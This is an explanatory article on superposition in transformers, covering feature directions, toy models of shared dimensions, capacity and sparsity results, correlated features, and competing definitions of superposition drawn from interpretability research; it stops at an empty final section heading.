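# Superposition in Transformers: Compressed Sensing and the Evidence from Compiled Models

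## What does it mean for a network to store more features than dimensions?

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving the properties overlapping directions, and that this works because any one input has only a few of them. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a trained network's weights and internal values to try to work out what the network computes. It draws on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries.

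### Vectors inside a transformer

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A list of m numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of m dimensions. Most of what follows is about the directions of these vectors.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The neurons are the units in the middle, where the nonlinear function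 is applied.

Each part of the block adds its output to the vector at a position instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Layers communicate only through this stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

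Researchers want to name what these vectors contain, partly out of curiosity and partly for safety. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never, for example, deliberately deceive. Testing covers only the situations somebody thought to test. A complete list of what a model represents would support claims about the whole model, including the parts nobody had thought to look for.

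### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) add in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that most humans should be able to recognise the property, though researchers disagree about what should count as a feature.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. For n features and m dimensions it amounts to a short formula:

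h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here f lists the n feature values for one input, with zeros for absent features. Each wᵢ is a feature direction, the vector that feature i adds to the activations after scaling by the feature's value. The matrix W has these directions as its columns, and the activation vector h, which has m entries, is the sum of the scaled directions. Only the step from f to h is linear. Whether a text is in French, for example, is a complicated function of its tokens that earlier layers have to compute.

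A good deal of evidence supports something like this. In word embeddings, which older language systems used to represent each word as a vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, can detect the sentiment of a text or the state of a board game, and adding a suitable vector to the activations can steer a model's behaviour. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) points out that this evidence mixes the claim that features enter the activations linearly, as in the formula, with the claim that a linear probe can recover them, which the formula does not by itself guarantee.

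Not everything in a model's activations fits the formula h = Wf. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to formulate the linear representation hypothesis, and that models may store some quantities, such as coordinates, in ways that break the rules of adding and scaling. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks when applied at four different lengths. That should not happen if length only encodes how strongly a feature is present. The formula still captures a surprising amount about activations, and the theory of superposition mostly assumes it.

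### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has m = 2 dimensions and has to hold n = 3 features: the text is in French, it mentions a dog, it is a question. Give them three directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The simplest way to read a feature back is to take the inner product of h with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others, so the readout for French is f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃. The last two terms are interference, which is error in reading one feature caused by other active features with overlapping directions.

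| Input | f | h | Readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| French, dog | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| French, dog, question | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the errors are all negative, and a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero removes them. When two are active, the same step leaves both at half their true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so the layer represents a French question about a dog the same way as a text with none of these properties.

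A better decoder can recover the middle row exactly if feature values are never negative and at least one is always zero. The vector (0.5, 0.87) could have come from f = (1, 1, 0), but also from (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) or (2, 2, 1), because adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change h. Only one non-negative candidate, (1, 1, 0), contains a zero, so the decoder can recover all three values from two numbers instead of three. Compressed sensing is the general theory of when such recovery is possible.

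When n features share m dimensions and n is greater than m, no choice of directions lets linear readouts recover every feature without interference. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Overlap does not always cause interference, because a feature can be read along a vector other than its own direction. In two dimensions, for example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap heavily, yet reading with (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns both features without error. Garg and colleagues build their analysis on this freedom, since a readout has little interference if its reading vector is close to perpendicular to the *other* features' directions. But when n exceeds m, choosing different reading vectors cannot remove all the interference. The strengths of every readout's response to every feature form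 an n-by-n matrix, and without interference this would be the identity matrix, which has rank n. Because all the information has passed through m numbers, the actual matrix has rank at most m, so some readout must pick up a feature it should ignore.

### Why sparsity makes interference tolerable

The damage depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three features is active with probability p, independently of the others. At p = 0.5, half of all inputs have two or more active features, and the scheme garbles them. At p = 0.01, about 3 inputs in 100 have any active feature, and only about 3 in 10,000 have two or more. Sparsity means that only a few of the n features are active on any one input. It doesn't change the overlaps between the features' directions, but it makes them matter less often.

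Features can overlap less in high-dimensional space than three features do in two dimensions. Two directions drawn at random in m dimensions typically have an inner product of around 1/√m in magnitude, which is 0.01 for m = 10,000. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, and the errors they cause are randomly positive or negative, the total error is about 0.045, which is small compared with a true value of 1. If 10,000 others are active, the error is about as large as the signal.

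The argument also holds without assuming random signs. If at most k features are active, with values no larger than 1, and every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then the total error stays below ε even when every error has the same sign. Garg and colleagues use this bound to show that the number of features a layer can hold may grow exponentially with its number of dimensions when k and ε are fixed.

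Features in language are plausibly sparse, since a given passage touches on only a tiny share of the things a model has information about. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues guessed that language models know of several of the paper's authors, although their names surely appear less than once in a million tokens. A dimension reserved for one of these people would go unused nearly all the time. This doesn't show that training produces overlapping directions in language models. The paper's small networks, trained on artificial data, developed them only when the features were sparse enough.

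### Polysemantic neurons

The idea of superposition grew out of observations of single neurons. Some neurons appear to represent one feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the problem back to 2013 work on vision models, which found individual neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

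Superposition offers an explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in compound words, which a language model has to recognise from separate tokens. One neuron seemed to detect a particular phrase, but in a larger body of text it responded to many unrelated phrases. Yet the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. Superposition suits two-token phrases well because only one can end at any given token.

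However, a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons could have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not interfere because their directions are perpendicular. For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the feature directions and by whether a decoder can read the features back, and leaves neurons out of the definition.

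In late 2026 several researchers questioned the original observation itself. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the early evidence, some of it Cammarata's own, was misread, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one recent language model have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that most neurons have a single dominant role, but grant that some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron they describe is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it contributes "John" to the output in both cases.

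These findings are much more relevant to MLP neurons than to the residual stream, which has no neurons. One could rotate the stream's axes and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no special reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. The shortage of dimensions is also worst in the stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream but doubts it in the neurons.

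### From word senses to superposition

The mathematical form of the idea is older than the puzzle about neurons. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied sparse coding, which describes each item of data as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Arora, Li and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016; journal version 2018). They claimed that the single vector for a word with several senses, such as "tie", is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had.

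They tested this by replacing every occurrence of two unrelated words with a single made-up token, training a vector for that token, and comparing it with the predicted sum. For one standard kind of embedding, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.91 with ten pairs of words and still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. For real words, they fitted a dictionary of about n = 2,000 directions in m = 300 dimensions and allowed each word at most k = 5 of them. The directions for "tie" corresponded to clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, less convincingly, opera singers. The last one or two directions assigned to a word were often mistakes.

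Research on neurons led to a similar picture. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, brought polysemantic neurons and the word "superposition" into the study of how networks compute. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* connected the two lines of research and made the link to compressed sensing explicit. It credited Arora and colleagues with the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that its authors knew of.

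A clean test has been hard to get since then. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the extraction of millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with far fewer dimensions, as direct evidence of superposition. The extraction used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rebuild a model's activations from a wide and mostly inactive layer. If those millions are the model's own features, their directions must overlap. But an autoencoder with a million units returns up to a million directions whatever the model contains. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Nobody has an independent list of a trained model's features to check the extracted ones against.

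Compressed sensing theorems about this kind of storage guarantee recovery from surprisingly few dimensions, but they assume decoders that may do far more computation than a single network layer can. Models with a known program may supply the missing test. A compiler called Tracr turns short written programs into transformer weights, so the resulting model's features can be read from the program. An experimenter can then compress the model's residual stream into fewer dimensions and see what happens to those features.

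## When does training make features share dimensions?

Overlapping directions can help a network when features are sparse, but training won't necessarily find them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether it does, using networks small enough to inspect completely, and most later theory starts from their model.

### The toy model

The input is an artificial list of n feature values. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, h = Wf, and then tries to rebuild it:

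f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network reads each feature along its own direction, so the readouts depend on WᵀW, the n-by-n table of inner products between feature directions, or overlap matrix. The bias b adds a constant to each readout. Training adjusts W and b to reduce a weighted squared error:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a stand-in for how much that feature would help a real network with its task. After training, the model has stored the features whose directions have length near 1 and dropped those whose directions have shrunk to length 0.

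When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, and all the features are always active (p = 1), it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At p = 0.2 it stores four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, or 80 in 20, behave similarly. Sharing starts among the less important features and reaches the most important ones only when p is small. Without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions keeps the m most important features at every level of sparsity, and they never share dimensions.

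To see why the ReLU matters so much, compare what the network gains and loses by storing an extra feature. For a slightly simplified linear version, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network stores more features and the second rises as their directions overlap. In the linear model, storing more than m features is never worth the interference. The ReLU changes the balance by removing negative interference when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias can remove small positive interference too, though it also shrinks the true values.

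### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer has a single dimension. It stores them in opposite directions, as h = f₁ − f₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). With p = 0.05:

| (f₁, f₂) | Probability | h | Readouts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
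| (0, 0) | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features are active, so the expected total error is 2p² = 0.005. Giving f₁ the whole dimension and always reading f₂ as 0 has an expected error of p = 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2. Reading f₂ as its average value, p, instead of 0 reduces the error of not sharing to p(1 − p) = 0.0475, and sharing is then better when p is below 1/3.

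One can also score each feature separately, as 1 minus its squared error divided by its variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Each feature has a squared error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its score is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.947 at p = 0.05. The score approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

No linear decoder can do this. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which gives 0.55 when only f₁ is active and −0.45 when only f₂ is. Its score is exactly 1/2 for every p, because half the variation in h comes from the other feature. The total error is p(1 − p), the same as dropping one feature and guessing its average, so sharing the dimension does not reduce the error without the nonlinear step.

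Whether two features share a dimension also depends on their relative importance. Suppose errors on f₁ have weight 1 and errors on f₂ have weight I. The weighted error is (1 + I)p² if the features share, Ip if f₂ is dropped, and p if f₁ is dropped. Sharing gives the smallest error when I is between p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p. Outside that range, the more important feature gets the dimension to itself. The range is 1/19 to 19 at p = 0.05, narrows to about 0.43 to 2.3 at p = 0.3, and vanishes at p = 0.5.

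Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes when they trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the features' sparsity and relative importance. The exact boundaries between outcomes differ because their active features took values between 0 and 1. The boundaries looked sharp, and the researchers called them phase changes because the best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross.

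Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the bias-free version exactly in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, and found a fourth outcome. When both features are important and often active, the network can give them nearly the same direction and output their average for each. He also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly from one arrangement to another. Shi and colleagues point out that the diagrams from trained networks show the arrangement that training reached, which need not be the best one.

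### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With many features of equal importance and equal sparsity, the stored features form regular shapes. In a network with n = 400 and m = 30, Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others gets 1. In a triangle, such as the one for French, dog and question, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured values clustered around a few such fractions:

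| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A layer with 30 dimensions contains many of these small shapes, each in its own subspace perpendicular to the others. Features interfere only with others in the same shape, which limits how many errors can add up in one readout. Opposite pairs were the most common shape over a wide range of sparsity.

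The shapes become distorted when features differ. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature more frequent pushes the other four away from it, and making it rarer lets them move closer. Once it is rare enough, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the fifth feature is no longer represented.

Several groups, including researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, quickly reproduced the basic results. But Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that they were partly a quirk of the model. They were at least partly right, since features in a different toy model from the same year shared dimensions without forming the small shapes.

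### Dimensions as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated sharing as an allocation problem. Their feature capacity is the same quantity as the fraction Dᵢ. The capacities in a layer can add up to at most m, so training in effect divides m units of capacity among n features.

When capacity is divided among features to minimize the loss, a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. If it helped one feature more than another, moving some capacity to that feature would lower the loss further. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would help less than it does for the features that share. It gets a full dimension of its own if extra capacity still helps more than that when the feature already has a full dimension. This explains why so many features in the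 trained networks had a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

Whether any features share depends on whether returns diminish. If each extra bit of capacity helps less than the last, splitting a dimension between features can make sense. If it helps more, the best plan is to fill up some features and drop the rest. Scherlis and colleagues could calculate which case holds in a model with squares in place of the ReLU, where the network has to output a weighted sum of squared feature values, Σvᵢfᵢ². With features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

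(κ − 1) Σᵢ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

with the second sum again over pairs of different features. The number κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value, and it is large when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. A large κ makes errors on the features themselves expensive compared with interference, so it favours overlap. The threshold is κ = 3, the value for a normal distribution. At or below it, every feature gets a full dimension or nothing. Above it, features of intermediate importance share.

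Sparsity raises κ. For a feature that is active with probability p and uniformly distributed around zero when active, κ = 1.8/p, so sharing becomes possible when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, κ is 36, and features can share dimensions if their importance is below the level needed for a full dimension by no more than a factor of 17.5.

The threshold of 3 applies only to this loss and to independent features, so it isn't a general test for superposition. The broad pattern holds more widely. In numerical experiments with ReLU and another common nonlinearity, Scherlis and colleagues again saw all-or-nothing storage when features were only mildly sparse, and shared dimensions when they were sparser.

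The squared model doesn't reproduce this geometry. Its sharing features form one large block in which many of them overlap, with no separate pairs or pentagons. This makes a layer harder to interpret, because every choice of axes leaves some that mix many features, whereas small blocks would allow axes that each mix only a few.

### Thousands of identical features

Real networks are far larger than these toy models, so later work studied the ReLU model at large n. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, trained versions with up to thousands of identical features and a separate decoder matrix. The individual weights looked random, but their statistics were very regular. In one network with 512 features and p = 0.045, every feature's response to itself was about 1.29, every bias about −0.18, and the responses to other features looked like noise around zero.

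Each readout then adds up many small contributions from other features, and the sum behaves like noise drawn from a normal distribution. The loss depends on only three numbers: the readout's response to its own feature, the bias, and the size of the noise. The first two can take any value, but the variance of the noise relative to the signal is at least (4p − 3p²)/12 × (n/m − 1). This minimum grows with the number of features per dimension.

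To check that nothing else mattered, Cowsik and colleagues built weights by hand that reach this floor. The matrix has a pattern resembling a Persian rug, and its loss matches that of the trained networks almost exactly. At this scale, the detailed arrangement of the directions seems to make no difference as long as the statistics are right.

The analysis also shows how the error depends on r = m/n, the number of dimensions per feature. When r is much smaller than p, the error per feature is about p/3, roughly what the network would get by ignoring the feature. When r is much larger than p, the error falls to about p²/r, up to logarithmic factors. Replacing the ReLU with any other function that treats each readout separately improves this by at most a constant factor. Most of the remaining error is in the values of active features, because the network can largely silence the inactive ones.

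Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found in *Emergent phases of superposition* that training often treats features differently, whereas this account treats them all alike. With n = 10,000 identical features, 50 of them active on average, narrow networks split the features into two groups. One group had directions of ordinary length and the other had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Even then, the network stored more than m features. As m grew, the stored group expanded until it included all the features, at a width roughly proportional to the number of active features times a logarithm. So a feature can go unstored just because the layer is too narrow.

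Below that width, extra dimensions reduce the loss only slowly. Above it, the loss falls roughly as 1/m, and the analysis in *The Persian Rug* fits well. Guo and colleagues found that when some features are more frequent than others, the network tends to store the frequent ones first. It then needs more width to store every feature, but its loss is lower because the features it misses rarely occur.

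Whether features share dimensions depends on the training procedure as well as the data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varied weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, and found that smaller weight decay gave stronger superposition with the same data. This held for several distributions of feature frequency. Features can share neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights attach several features to one neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations keeps them there.

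### Features that occur together

All of these results assume independent features, but features of language are not independent. In the two-feature example, h = f₁ − f₂ stores both features without error if they are never active together, but if they are always active together, h is always zero and both are lost.

In the networks Elhage and colleagues trained, features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions. Features that occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones otherwise. When space was tightest, the network merged these features into one direction and stored roughly their sum.

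*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tested the ReLU model on real correlations. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions, and each input records which of these words appear in a stretch of text. Interference can help here because some words, such as "December" and "Christmas", often appear together. When the direction for "December" raises the readout for "Christmas", the higher readout is usually correct. If "Christmas" is absent, the ReLU and a negative bias can suppress the false reading.

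Words about the Beatles show the effect most clearly. The network's recovery scores for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames are above 0.5 in ordinary text but close to 0 when each word appears alone. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the readout. It's debatable whether such a network stores the word or infers it from context.

Unlike pairs and pentagons, the resulting geometry clusters related words and places the months in a circle in calendar order, much as researchers have found in language models. A linear decoder recovers the months with a score of 0.98, although none of their directions are perpendicular. In a network with m = 800, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words at a threshold of 0.5, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

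Clusters were distinct at m = 200 and weaker at m = 800, but adding weight decay restored them. Storing n features separately requires directions whose squared lengths total about n, while capturing only the m main patterns of co-occurrence requires a total of m. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it favours the second strategy. The paper doesn't establish in general when training favours each strategy, and it covers only networks whose decoder reuses the encoder's directions.

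A circle alone is not proof of this mechanism. Networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) have uncorrelated inputs but also develop circles, because the calculation uses sines and cosines, which trace out a circle when plotted together.

### What the loss counts as an error

The squared error in the toy model covers every feature, including the inactive ones. Since most features are inactive on any given input, much of training goes toward reducing false readings. Changing how the error treats inactive features greatly changes the result.

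With the usual loss, a network with two dimensions and no ReLU would store only two of 100 features. Training finds directions for all 100 when each input has one target feature, with a value between 0 and 1, plus some weaker background features, and the loss scores only the readout of the target. In one such network, 31 of the features had the largest readout when presented alone. More than 50 did when the network was trained without background features.

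But the loss counts only the target feature's readout, which excludes the interference that a ReLU would otherwise have to remove. If 100 directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart. Setting one feature to 1 gives each neighbour a readout of 0.998, and the loss doesn't include that error. A later layer that used all the readouts would receive false signals for dozens of inactive features. So the experiment shows that superposition doesn't strictly require a nonlinear decoder, but only for a task that is much easier than reading every feature accurately. Whether all 100 features count as stored depends on whether the decoder has to read all of them accurately or only the target.

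## Why is superposition hard to define rigorously?

Elhage and colleagues write that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions". Applying this definition to a network requires counting the features it stores, and the count depends on what qualifies as a feature and how well a decoder must be able to read it.

Elhage and colleagues also give an algebraic definition, in which a linear representation exhibits superposition if its overlap matrix WᵀW has no inverse. This definition is precise but too broad, because WᵀW never has an inverse when there are more features than dimensions, whatever the weights are. For example, when their toy network had two dimensions for five features that were always active, it represented two features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. No two features shared a dimension, but the 5-by-5 overlap matrix had rank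 2 and therefore no inverse. Leaving the dropped features out of the matrix fixes this case but requires knowing which features the network represents.

### What counts as a feature

In a toy model, the features are the entries of the input list. Language models have no such list, so Elhage and colleagues considered three ways to define a feature.

The broadest definition of a feature is any function of the input. Suppose a layer stores "cat" and "car" along two perpendicular directions. A linear readout can recover both values, as well as cat + car, cat − car, and every other weighted sum of the two. If all of these count as features, the layer holds infinitely many features in two dimensions, and every other layer that stores anything also holds infinitely many. Elhage and colleagues objected that cat and car seem to be features in a way that cat + car is not, partly because the same features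 form reliably in different models. That seems right, but it doesn't give a rule for telling features from mixtures.

Another option is to count as features only properties that people can understand. This would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that the protein-folding model AlphaFold represented but chemists had not discovered. It also wouldn't settle the number of features, because people can divide up the same facts in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. With another neuron for playing soccer, a layer could represent "living female soccer player" as a combination of three features. Counting the combination as a fourth feature gives four features in three neurons. A probe would detect the combination well using all three neurons but poorly using only one, and we would expect the same pattern from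 superposition.

Word senses raise the same problem in real measurements. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both lenders and rivers represents one feature if the feature is the word, and two if each sense is a feature. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activity for 407 such words in nine transformers. The same word in two different senses produced more similar activity than two different words with the same meaning, with average cosine similarities of 0.117 and 0.076 in the largest model (70 billion parameters). The researchers conclude that standard measures attribute to superposition some overlap that comes from shared words. The size of the error is less clear. In the small model GPT-2, their correction reclassified only about 7 to 10% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, which they consider a lower bound.

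Elhage and colleagues preferred a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because the features of one network then depend on a larger network that may not exist. The set of features may also change with the size of the network. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. It is unclear whether "capital letters" would still be a feature in the larger model.

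Researchers also use the word "feature" for the units of a sparse autoencoder. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this meaning differs from the one in toy models. A toy model's features are known properties of the data, while an autoencoder's features are directions that help reconstruct activations, and nothing guarantees that the two match. Different training runs can produce different sets of features, and a wider autoencoder may split a "scientist" unit into separate units for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) suggests that large models use at least hundreds of millions of features, but says the actual number is poorly understood.

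A definition of superposition can avoid this dispute by taking the list of features as given. Whether a network exhibits superposition may then depend on which list is used.

### Polysemantic neurons are not enough

A layer with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that polysemantic neurons can also occur in a layer without more features than neurons, so finding them is no substitute for counting features, which is hard. It also warns that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

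For example, rotating the directions of two features that each have their own neuron by 45 degrees gives the earlier pair, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The rotation makes both neurons polysemantic but creates no interference, and rotating back restores one neuron per feature.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident in a layer with enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues explain how in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and an earlier write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*. Their simplest network has at least as many neurons as features, and each training input contains exactly one feature. A penalty on activations pulls all of a feature's weights toward zero equally, while the benefit of representing the feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. The largest weight therefore grows while the others shrink to zero, so the random starting weights determine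 which neuron represents the feature.

In a network with n features and m neurons, two given features start out favouring the same neuron with probability 1/m. Half the time their weights on it have the same sign, and the resulting interference pushes at least one of them off the neuron. Otherwise one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, and both stay because the ReLU at the output removes the interference. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, this predicts about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For n = 256 that is 64 when m = 256 and 4 when m = 4,096, and trained networks over this range roughly matched the formula. Even with sixteen neurons per feature, some features still shared a neuron, which is a difficulty for an account of features based on "sufficiently large" networks.

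Unlike the rotated pair, these features overlap, since the two that share a neuron have opposite directions. But the layer has no more features than dimensions, and many of its neurons are unused. Sharing a neuron causes no interference, because no input contains two features. This counts as superposition if the definition requires only overlap, but not if it also requires more features than dimensions.

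### One number could store everything

Even with an agreed list, "more features than dimensions" is trivial to achieve if activations can be arbitrarily precise. Any number of on/off features can be stored in a single dimension if their directions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The activation h is then a number whose binary digits are the feature values. If only features 1 and 3 are active, h is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625. A decoder that reads the digits recovers every feature, even if the features aren't sparse. The encoder is an ordinary linear map, h = Wf.

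No real network could rely on this, because feature 50 changes h by less than 10⁻¹⁵. A limit on precision rules it out. Suppose each coordinate lies between −R and R, and a decoder can only distinguish values that are at least δ apart. One coordinate then has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values, and m coordinates have at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ combinations. As Shi and colleagues put it, storing N different messages requires

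log₂ N ≤ m log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, a coordinate has 201 distinguishable values, or about 7.65 bits, so one dimension can hold at most seven on/off features if every combination may occur. The limit is much higher when features are sparse. A million features with at most 20 active at once have about 2³³⁸ possible combinations, which the bound allows to fit in 45 dimensions.

The bound only counts messages, though. It doesn't show that the feature values enter the activations linearly, or that a network could do the decoding. A definition of superposition therefore also needs a condition on the decoder.

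### Overlap and recovery

Prieto and colleagues proposed a definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that Shi and colleagues adopt in their survey. It takes as given the features, the distribution of their values and the encoder W, and it uses the same recovery score as the two-feature example, 1 minus a feature's squared error divided by its variance. For a chosen tolerance ε, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

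- **Overlap:** every feature in the set has a direction with a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set.
- **Recovery:** a single decoder gives every feature in the set a score of at least 1 − ε.

The rotated pair fails the overlap condition no matter how polysemantic its neurons are. Independent features that a network has dropped fail the recovery condition, because a decoder can do no better than guess their average. The triangle of French, dog and question features passes if no two of the three are ever active at once.

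The definition also distinguishes linear superposition, where some linear decoder reaches the tolerance for a feature, from nonlinear superposition, where only a nonlinear decoder does. The months in the network trained on Wikipedia words, for example, are in linear superposition.

A set can meet both conditions without having more than m members. Shi and colleagues therefore add a measure they call the packing degree, which is the size of the largest set that meets both conditions, divided by m. A value above 1 means the layer has more recoverable features than dimensions.

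Lower values are harder to interpret. A layer that stores m features perfectly in perpendicular directions has a packing degree of 0, because no set of its features meets the overlap condition. With two features in two dimensions, tilting one direction by 1° raises the value to 1, although a linear decoder can still read both features perfectly. An invertible linear map can also make perpendicular directions overlap, and if the next layer's weights reverse the map, the model's behavior doesn't change. So when a layer has no more features than dimensions, whether they overlap may depend only on the choice of coordinates. Testing whether one decoder can recover more than m features is more informative.

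### The verdict depends on the decoder and the inputs

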